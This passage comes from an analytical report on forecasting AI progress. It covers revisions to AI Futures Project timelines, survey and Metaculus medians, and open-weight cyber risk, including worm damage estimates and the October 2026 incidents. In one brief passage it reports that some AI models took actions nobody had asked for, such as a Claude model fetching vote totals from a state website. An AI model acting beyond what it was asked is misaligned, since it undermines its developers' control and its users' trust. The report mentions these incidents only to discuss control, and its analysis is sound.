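Past errors can narrow the choice of spread a little. AI 2027's pace factor of about 1.5 in its first grading is a log error of 0.4, which would be unusual with a spread of 0.1 and ordinary with 0.3 or 0.5. But too few sets of forecasts have results to estimate the spread well. A forecaster can at least choose it before the milestone arrives, as Christiano did with his update, so that excitement doesn't influence the choice.

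The model may also be wrong to use normal distributions, which keep the weight at 0.26 however extreme the arrival. If A had come in month 1, the formula would have put the shared pace factor at 0.43. An arrival that early should make the forecaster ask whether A was trivial or their view of AI progress as a whole was wrong, and the formula can't be used to tell which. The forecaster should largely ignore the extreme case if single milestones sometimes have enormous errors of their own, but give it much more weight if the pace of AI as a whole sometimes changes enormously.

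A forecaster who distrusts the formula can put probabilities directly on the four explanations. With 30% for an easy milestone, 30% for a jump, 20% for a doubled rate and 20% for a misleading test, the average date for B is

0.3 × 48 + 0.3 × 36 + 0.2 × 24 + 0.2 × 48 ≈ month 40

This happens to agree with the Bayesian result for an easy milestone, but the dates being averaged range from month 24 to month 48. Someone preparing for B should consider the whole range, since B may well arrive near one end of it.

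People may not follow any such calculation when the news is dramatic. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If the pattern holds for AI milestones, forecasters will tend to revise too far after one early arrival and not far enough after five independent ones. Carlsmith describes being swayed by a 2023 paper that put 25 AI characters in a small simulated town. He felt himself becoming more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation, although he would have said a year earlier that such experiments were very likely. Forecasters can check for this kind of overreaction by asking what probability they would have given the event the day before.

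Carlsmith also warns against the opposite error of keeping a bad forecast because a large revision would look inconsistent. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems did exist. He soon found that too low and more than doubled his estimate. By the 1 in x rule, he should have thought an increase that large less than 50% likely when he wrote the 5%. He concluded that the original number had been wrong and that it was better to say "oops". The Bayesian weight is appropriate only if the forecaster's first dates and spreads expressed what they believed. If they were a quick guess, the forecaster should make a new forecast from all the evidence instead of moving the old one by 26% of the error.

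## How forecasters have revised their dates

Few forecasters publish their old date, their new date and the reason for the change. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, does this most fully. It moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. The group forecasts when AI will take over programming and AI research, not when it will carry out cyberattacks, but it faced the same problem of what to do with the dates of later milestones when progress differs from the forecast.

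The project defines an Automated Coder as an AI that the leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. A Superhuman AI Researcher makes the company's human researchers unnecessary in the same way. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the project treats it as artificial general intelligence (AGI).

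### Two forecasters since 2021

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median AGI dates of Eli Lifland and AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. The last row below applies the shift of about 1.5 years that the project announced in April 2026.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
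| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland made his ten-year revision in July 2022 because he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. The record is unusually good, but it does not include a reason for the largest single revision after 2021, from 2050 to 2038. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he made that change, though he suspects GPT-4 contributed.

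In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. According to the project, the newspapers compared 2027, the year he had thought most likely, with a new median or a model output. The most likely year usually comes before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Lifland told AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began, but that his median had moved to 2028 by publication. Measured from median to median, the delay was therefore about two and a half years rather than nearly four.

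### Later dates in 2025

Most of the delay came from the forecasters' reasoning and not from slow AI progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the group's new model with the one behind AI 2027. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new one predicted it in December 2031. The project divides the five years roughly as follows:

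| Change in the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI that does part of AI research | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The project attributes only 0.6 of those years, or 12%, to time horizons growing more slowly than expected. The largest share comes from correcting two mistakes in the old model. It ignored that software research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and a programming error exaggerated how much partly capable AI would speed up the work.

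In December 2025, Kokotajlo also said he would move his dates earlier if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026 or benchmark trends kept their pace, and later if revenue no more than doubled. He thought the trends were more likely than not to slow within a year or two.

In the same post he mentioned private information and wrote, "I currently expect this update to be towards somewhat shorter timelines." He still kept the model's median as his own, which is consistent only if he thought a move to later dates, though less likely, would be large enough to offset the likelier move to earlier ones.

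### April 2026: a faster trend and a lower threshold

Three months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his Automated Coder median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had assumed that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months and Lifland 4.5. They cited a new version of METR's tests that showed a faster trend, their own further analysis of the data, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

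Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The definition of the milestone stayed the same, but the test result he used as a proxy for it became easier to reach.

Lifland gave figures in a reply on the AI Futures Project blog that show the effect of each change. With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, increasing the doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 delays the Automated Coder from June to October 2028. Raising the required horizon from 1 year to Lifland's 125 years then delays it to December 2029. This second change adds about seven doublings but only 14 months, or about two months per doubling instead of 4.5, because the model assumes that later doublings come faster.

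If those effects scale evenly, the shorter doubling time moved Kokotajlo's date by about 12 months (three half-month steps of 4 months each), and the lower threshold moved it by about 3 months (log2(3) × 2). Together, the two changes explain most of the roughly 17 months between late 2029 and mid-2028. With a constant doubling time of 4 months, the lower threshold alone would have moved the date by about 6 months. Lifland's date moved at least as far, although the update mentions no change to his threshold, which also suggests that the faster trend caused most of the revision.

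Kokotajlo used Opus 4.6 in his forecast both as a data point on the trend and as a reason to lower the threshold the trend had to reach. This is legitimate if the model was more useful in practice than its measured time horizon suggested, but it double-counts the evidence if he was impressed by the same coding skill that METR had measured.

Corrections to the measurements can reverse part of such a revision. In March 2026 METR fixed a problem in its method, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so at 4 months per doubling it delays every threshold by 1.3 months. If the estimates for older models stay the same, the trend also flattens. Four doublings in 16 months become 3.7, which raises the doubling time from 4 months to about 4.35. By Lifland's figures, that adds roughly 3 months to the date of an Automated Coder.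 Together, the two delays come to about 4 months, which would be a quarter of Kokotajlo's April revision, without any change in what the models could do.

### August 2026: the pace of AI 2027

By August the project no longer wanted to depend on time horizons alone. Its update of 16 August added a method that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all:

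months to an Automated Coder = doubling time × log2[(uplift required − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The formula gives 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. The date depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. A survey of Anthropic's staff put it at 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. An uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, would push it back to about May 2029.

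In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend, in effect treating the model as about five and a half months early. It thus took the early arrival as a one-off jump and tried to keep it from speeding up the rest of its forecast.

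Their other new method scales AI 2027 by the pace of progress so far. The scenario starts in April 2025, and the AI Futures Project used the start of 2027 as its date for the Automated Coder. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the calculation is

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ 0.75 = 2027.6

or mid-2027. At 60% it gives early 2028, and at 90% it gives March 2027. This is full proportional scaling, but Kokotajlo moved his forecast only one month earlier because of it.

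The estimated pace was about 65% in April. It rose to 70–90% partly because the graders dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an author agreed that they perhaps should also have dropped public awareness of AI, their worst prediction, because it doesn't affect how fast capabilities grow. Dropping it would have raised the estimate further.

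Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that the extrapolations from time horizons, uplift and revenue closely agreed. But the same few people chose the parameters for all three, and the project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

The meaning of the forecast dates also changed in August. Before then, some authors had tried to predict what would happen, while others had assumed that nobody would slow AI down. Since then, all their dates have assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Differences between the earlier and later dates therefore reflect both new evidence and the changed assumption.

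The post also estimates how far behind Chinese models were. The blog version puts the lag at about seven months on Epoch AI's general index. The forum version gives four months, and adds that such a short lag would imply a Chinese equal of Mythos Preview, "which seems false". Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 two days earlier. The forum version was probably right about general ability, but GLM-5.3 soon matched Mythos Preview at building complete exploits.

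### November 2026: a measurement of the pace itself

The largest revision followed a report by METR on progress inside Anthropic. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7.

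In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. He had put the Superhuman AI Researcher's median at about the end of 2028, and Lifland had put it at around 2030. On 10 November every author of the post thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They reached this view partly by comparing several methods:

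| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

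The last method is a direct form of Bayesian updating. The model produces many possible histories, and the forecasters discard those that don't match the new observation. When they also required the histories to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because growth since then had been slower than in many of the remaining histories. The method's weakness is that it keeps only histories that were very unlikely under the model, so the answer depends on assumptions that ordinary results had never tested. The group looked for the reason its model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

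By this measure, AI was also five months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario reaches a 1.7-fold speed-up about 24 months after its start, and Anthropic had reached it in 19, a pace factor of 0.79. In August, the project's average across many measures was a pace factor of about 1.33. The August figure averages many quantities, while the November one covers only AI's contribution to research, and METR's estimate of that contribution is very uncertain. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't mean that AI progress went from slow to fast in three months.

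### The revisions against simple rules

The three rules from the previous section (a shift by the lead so far, a partial update with a weight of 0.26, and full proportional scaling) give a rough standard for these changes. For Lifland in 2022, the early milestone is 50% on MATH, which the crowd had expected in 2025. For Kokotajlo in April 2026, the calculation uses the drop in doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months. For November, the calculation assumes that progress had doubled in speed and was 13 months ahead of where it would have been at 75% of AI 2027's pace.

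| Revision | Old median | Shift | Partial update | Full scaling | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, AGI, July 2022 | 2060 | 2057 | 2048 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder, April 2026 | Late 2029 | October 2029 | July 2029 | October 2028 | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, Superhuman AI Researcher, November 2026 | End of 2028 | November 2027 | August 2028 | November 2027 | 2027 |
| Lifland, Superhuman AI Researcher, November 2026 | About 2030 | Mid-2029 | November 2029 | September 2028 | 2027 |

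Lifland's 2022 revision is close to the partial update, but the 2026 revisions are much larger. Kokotajlo's April date is a few months earlier than full scaling gives, and the lower threshold explains about that much difference. Full scaling would give early 2028 even if progress had tripled in speed, and Lifland's November date is earlier than that.

A weight of 0.26 is too low for these cases because it applies to a single milestone that may have been easy. The doubling time is based on many models, and METR tried to measure the pace directly. The forecasters also expect AI to keep speeding up its own development, so a faster pace today implies a still faster one next year. Their dates therefore depend heavily on how strong they think this effect is. Assuming a weaker effect added about two years to the forecast in 2025, and evidence of a strong effect helped remove about three years from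 Lifland's forecast in 2026.

### Surveys and crowds

AI researchers' forecasts in surveys have also moved earlier, though by less than the answers differ between questions. AI Impacts asks when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2060 in its 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. The survey does not follow a fixed group of people, so part of the change may come from who answered.

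In 2023 the survey also asked when all human occupations would become fully automatable. The answer was 2116, 69 years after the date given for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the two dates should not be that far apart. The gap is about five times the revision between 2022 and 2023. The answers also changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability. Revisions to the AI Impacts date are therefore meaningful only between rounds that asked the question the same way.

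Metaculus's median date for the first "weakly general AI" moved in the opposite direction, from April 2027 in August 2025 to August 2028 in July 2026, while models were beating one benchmark after another. One reason is that the event had not happened. In August 2025 the median wait was 20 months. If the chance of arrival was the same every month, the median wait would still have been 20 months in July 2026, and the median date would have moved to March 2028. That accounts for 11 of the 16 months of delay. If forecasters had also been unsure what that monthly chance was, as in the long-tailed example in the previous section, the median date would have moved to February 2029.

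The resolution criteria probably account for much of the rest. A single system has to pass a demanding Turing test, solve a set of ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training, and learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. A developer with a much stronger model has little commercial reason to run these tests, and a model trained on most of the internet may have seen ten or more of the exams. The forecast is therefore partly a guess about when someone will meet these conditions.

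Forecasters can also become less impressed by benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that someone may forecast a late date for human-level AI without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Such a person could predict every score correctly and see no reason to revise the date.

Metaculus's separate question about the first general AI system had a median of October 2032 in late July 2026. On 4 September, the day after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, a reader of the AI Futures Project blog reported a median of February 2033. Excitement about the newest model alone would not explain this four-month shift to a later date.

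### Whether dates follow the latest release

Critics say that forecasters at the AI Futures Project revise their dates in response to impressions of new models. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader inferred that the dates were fairly sensitive to the "general impressiveness of new models" and slightly sensitive to what people at AI companies predicted. A co-author replied that this was basically correct. Kokotajlo's lower threshold is the clearest example, since it came from an impression of one model and nobody can check it against a measurement.

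The authors do not revise their dates after every release. When a reader asked in August whether Astra had influenced the forecast, an author said it had not, because the forecasting model already includes stronger systems arriving every few months. They also moved their dates later during 2025, although new models came out that year too. Kokotajlo had named in advance some of the kinds of evidence behind the April revision, such as continued fast growth in time horizons and revenue.

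The total movement in Kokotajlo's dates is not suspicious either, because it was smaller than his stated uncertainty allowed. From January 2025 to August 2026, his median date for AGI went from 2027 to the end of 2030 and back to November 2028, according to a reader's report of the August charts. The squares of the individual changes add up to about 6 square years, and the November revision adds perhaps one more. In December 2025 he gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. With a median at the end of 2030, that implies a variance of at least 20 square years. The comparison is loose because Augenblick and Rabin's theorem applies to the expected date, not the median.

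Lifland's November revision passes a similar test. In December 2025 he put the 10th percentile for an Automated Coder at mid-2027. If he gave the harder Superhuman AI Researcher about a 10% chance by the end of 2027, he should have seen at most a one in five chance of ever raising it to 50%. A revision with those odds doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was bad.

The two men's continuing disagreement is harder to explain. They share data, a model and an employer, yet their Automated Coder medians were more than two years apart in January 2026 and still about two years apart in April. A reader raised this in August, and Lifland called it "somewhat concerning". Another reader thought the disagreement useful because it shows how widely forecasts can differ on the same evidence. Their dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher converged in the November report, but agreement after one dramatic result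 could also mean that both gave it too much weight.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year somewhat below 50%. But he thinks many forecasters should have revised months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal progress and METR's findings largely agreed. If he is right, the November revision was large because the forecasters who made it had discounted the companies' statements for too long. Waiting was still somewhat reasonable, since the companies benefit when people think their models are powerful.

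### Which revisions outsiders can check

The AI Futures Project publishes its parameters, full distributions and an interactive model, so readers can find faults. One reader noticed that Kokotajlo's August median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was a month later than his median for an AI that beats experts at almost everything, although the second capability should include the first. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher built a simplified version of the model.

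The dates are harder to grade. A reader objected that no company will ever have to choose between its programmers and its AI, so people could disagree for years about whether an Automated Coder exists. An author agreed that this was a weakness and asked for a better definition. Metaculus has written criteria and a continuous record of its medians, but the record doesn't show why forecasters changed their predictions. AI Impacts publishes its survey questions. Its headline dates are more than a decade away, but it also asks about 39 specific tasks, and in 2023 respondents gave most of them at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also predicts benchmark scores for particular years, including 2026, which can be checked even sooner.

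The AI Futures Project's November forecast could be proved wrong at the end of 2027 if no Superhuman AI Researcher exists by then. But the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the leading companies pause for several months, the AI Futures Project can say that this condition was not met, and nobody will be able to tell whether the date was right.

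## What early availability means for forecasts of harm

The release of a capable model does not by itself cause damage. Attackers must also want to cause it, turn the model's skill into exploits that work outside a test, and find targets whose owners have not yet repaired the flaws. A forecast of damage therefore needs one probability for a world with access and another for a world without it:

P(damage) = P(access) × P(damage given access) + P(no access) × P(damage given no access)

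When a model becomes available early, P(access) rises to 1. The two conditional probabilities don't change unless the release also provides new information about attackers or defenders.

### AI-enabled computer worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, estimated both conditional probabilities for attacks by worms that destroy or encrypt data. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the two large cases of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

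They think the main obstacle for attackers is obtaining what they call an elite exploit. Such an exploit works without any action by the user, gives the attacker extensive control of the machine, and affects very widely used software. The US National Security Agency had developed exploits like this. A group leaked them in April 2017, and both worms used them within two months.

Their model has five classes of attacker, three non-state and two state. For each class, it multiplies the probability that the class could launch such a worm within a year by the probability that at least one member would want to. The results, p₁ to p₅, give the chance of at least one attack:

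P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying this by the damage from one attack gives the expected damage for the year.

Halstead and Righetti also ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked respondents to assume that a study at the end of 2025 had found that frontier models enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. The default scenario also assumed that the models were open-weight and had no safeguards. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded in July and August 2025, though two of the experts answered a shorter version. The table shows their median probabilities of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. The last column divides these medians by the increases that Halstead and Righetti report, which are 3.5-fold for experts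 and 3-fold for superforecasters.

| Group | If the condition is met | With no further AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 41% | About 12% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 5% |

One worm since 2009, NotPetya, has done that much damage, a rate of about 6% a year. The two groups' answers differ almost as much as the condition changes them. The experts were also a convenience sample, and some had commented on drafts of the study. Halstead and Righetti treat all their figures as rough orders of magnitude.

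The respondents expected the condition to be met much later. The study's summary gives a median of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, but its main text gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates conservative. If the condition is met years earlier than forecast, the higher probability of damage also applies from that earlier date.

Nobody knows whether GLM-5.3 meets it. Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model at the level of Mythos would. But none of the exploits Anthropic had described was elite in every respect, and Anthropic's experts had used very large budgets to produce them. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that GLM-5.3 meets the condition, the superforecasters' figures imply

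0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 5% = 8%

for a full year, and the experts' figures imply about 21%.

Harm could also grow without elite exploits. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that privately run AI agents could help criminals with many tasks at once. If so, the worm study covers only part of the damage, and models weaker than GLM-5.3 could cause some of the damage.

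### The dispute over GLM-5.3

In early autumn 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become open-weight in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of change. He expected more security incidents, but an acceleration rather than a new kind of risk. He also quotes the warnings he was answering. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe". After GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic judged real-world harm likely.

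A quiet first month is weak evidence against the risk of a very large attack. If the experts' 41% estimate is right and the chance is the same every month, the chance of a $10 billion worm appearing in any one month is only about 4%. The survey's condition also allows three months for hackers to develop an exploit, and the three months after GLM-5.3's release ended in late November. Lambert's evidence is stronger against a prediction of frequent smaller attacks, because an increase in those should be visible sooner.

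The two sides may also disagree more about what to call the damage than about how much there will be. *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that criminals with open-weight models will do billions of dollars of damage, but treats this as ordinary crime on a larger scale, unlike a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would try not to alert its victims until it was ready. On the essay's view, society could respond to a $10 billion worm after it happened, but Wiblin might well call the same worm a disaster. To settle the dispute, a forecast would need an amount and a date, such as $10 billion of damage by the end of 2027 from attacks in which investigators confirm the use of an open-weight model.

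### October 2026

Within weeks of Lambert's first post, so many serious flaws and attacks came to light that security specialists called the month "Black October". The most important was a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, people had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody could make one work. Two security firms now did so with AI, Calif using OpenAI's frontier models and Google's Wiz using in-house ones.

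Details of the PHP flaws leaked before a patch was ready, and volunteers did much of the repair work. The maintainers published fixes on 21 October. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said that day that it had seen no attacks using the flaws, but five days later it listed them as actively exploited and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*). The internet company Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, but its figures don't show how many succeeded.

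Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* describes several other cases from the same weeks. AI's role differed greatly between them:

| Event | What AI did, according to the reports | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in PHP | Helped researchers find them and build a working attack | Sundararajan |
| Break-ins at more than 100 companies | Agents deployed by a criminal hacked them autonomously | Center for AI Safety, citing Reuters |
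| Attacks on hundreds of organisations | A tool called ARTEX automated them for a human attacker | Center for AI Safety, citing Microsoft |
| Microsoft's largest update, with over 1,400 fixes | Claude apparently helped find many of the flaws | Center for AI Safety |
| Attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets | Speculation only, with no public confirmation | Center for AI Safety |

Some of the month's other incidents came from plain human error, as Lake points out. In others, AI models did things that nobody had asked for. For example, a Claude model fetched vote totals from a public Georgia state website. Early reports that it had bypassed a paywall were wrong. Incidents like these concern developers' control over their own models, so they are weak evidence of what criminals do once a model is widely available.

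The two automated campaigns are the clearest evidence of real attacks with AI. The Center for AI Safety doesn't say which models the attackers used, so it would be premature to blame the release of GLM-5.3. The two firms would probably have found the PHP flaws even if Z.ai had kept its weights private, because neither needed an open-weight model to find them.

A rise in reported flaws can also reflect better defense. Google's researchers found that the monthly number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities had doubled during 2026 because of AI. In July, Epoch AI had interpreted a similar increase in disclosures and patches as a sign that Mythos-level models were mainly helping defenders, probably because access to them was restricted. It expected many more serious attacks if the capability became widely available. To test that prediction, a forecaster would have to count successful attacks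 rather than disclosed flaws.

On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for people who had not expected a turbulent period, and he gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted one. He thought the trouble had so far been confined to companies that run large digital products, though this could change.

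He also cited Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on security fixes for Firefox. One result was a web page that could take files from a visitor's computer. Lambert replied that an attacker still has to get people to visit the page, so an exploit is only one step towards harm. Anthropic accepts that an attack takes more than an exploit, but says that building the exploit used to be the step most limited by scarce expertise, and that frontier models have largely removed that limit. Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Exploits have become much easier to build, which makes harm more likely, but whether harm follows depends more than before on attackers' intentions and on how quickly people install updates.

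### What the head start bought

Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had about 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights were released. Halstead and Righetti had asked about a similar policy, in which vetted defenders get an unrestricted model four months before everyone else. The median respondent in both groups thought this would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm compared with immediate open release. Several respondents doubted that four months was enough, because defenders have so much software to check and repair.

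There is little evidence of how many vulnerabilities maintainers have repaired, out of the more than 10,000 that Project Glasswing found. The patching rate of under 1% dates from April, when the project had just begun. Microsoft's October update fixed over 1,400 flaws, but it came after GLM-5.3's release, and only some of those fixes can be credited to Claude.

Installation adds a further delay. In data from 2008 to 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. For widely used software today, Halstead and Righetti think 90% of installations plausibly happen within two weeks to three months. If maintainers need 90 days to write a fix and installation takes two weeks, the whole process takes 104 days. Defenders would then have had to report a flaw by mid-May for the fix to reach 90% of users before GLM-5.3's release. If installation takes three months, even the fix for a flaw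 reported on the first day would have missed that deadline.

The head start helps defenders more if attackers' models find flaws that defenders have already repaired. Halstead and Righetti are unsure how large this overlap is, because automation may lead everyone to the same flaws, but different models and instructions may lead them to different ones. They expect AI to raise the risk of worms in the first weeks and months, until users install the patches. Defenders may benefit after about 6 to 12 months, as companies replace old software with versions they have checked with AI before release. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Fortune that defence has not sped up the way attack has, but that AI might eventually install patches automatically.

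### Preparing for an uncertain date

A defender has to choose a date to be ready without knowing when attackers will get access. Being ready early wastes money, and being ready late leaves systems exposed. Suppose each month of lateness costs nine times as much as each month of earliness. Putting off readiness by a month saves one unit of cost if access has not yet come, and adds nine units if it has. The two balance when

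9 × P(access has come) = 1 × P(access has not come)

This holds when the probability that access has come is 10%, so the defender should prepare for the 10th percentile. In general, if being late is r times as bad as being early, the right percentile is 1 ÷ (1 + r). The median is right only if both are equally bad. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many papers to stock before knowing demand.

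The distribution from the start of this report gives a 10% chance of access by month 6, 50% by month 12 and 90% by month 30. We assume that the probability is spread evenly within each interval, starting from month 0, and that in the remaining 10% of cases, access arrives in month 36 on average.

| Ready in month | Chance of being late | Average months late | Average months early | Expected cost |
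|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 0.1 | 13.0 | 13.7 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.3 | 10.2 | 12.9 |
| 9 | 30% | 0.9 | 7.8 | 15.9 |
| 12 | 50% | 2.1 | 6.0 | 24.9 |

The averages include cases where the defender is zero months late or zero months early. Preparing for the median costs nearly twice as much as preparing for month 6, but it cuts the average time the defender is ready too early by about four months.

The ratio of nine is an assumption, and it should differ between measures. Faster patching, which the Five Eyes agencies urged in June, is useful no matter when access comes, so doing it early wastes little. By contrast, replacing a hospital's old equipment a year too soon wastes much more.

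How much the defender loses by being late also depends on the forecast of harm. If Lambert is right and the expected damage is only half as large, the ratio falls from 9 to 4.5 and the right percentile rises from the 10th to the 18th. In the example, that moves the date from month 6 to shortly after month 7. The defender could wait for the median only if the expected damage were about one-ninth as large.
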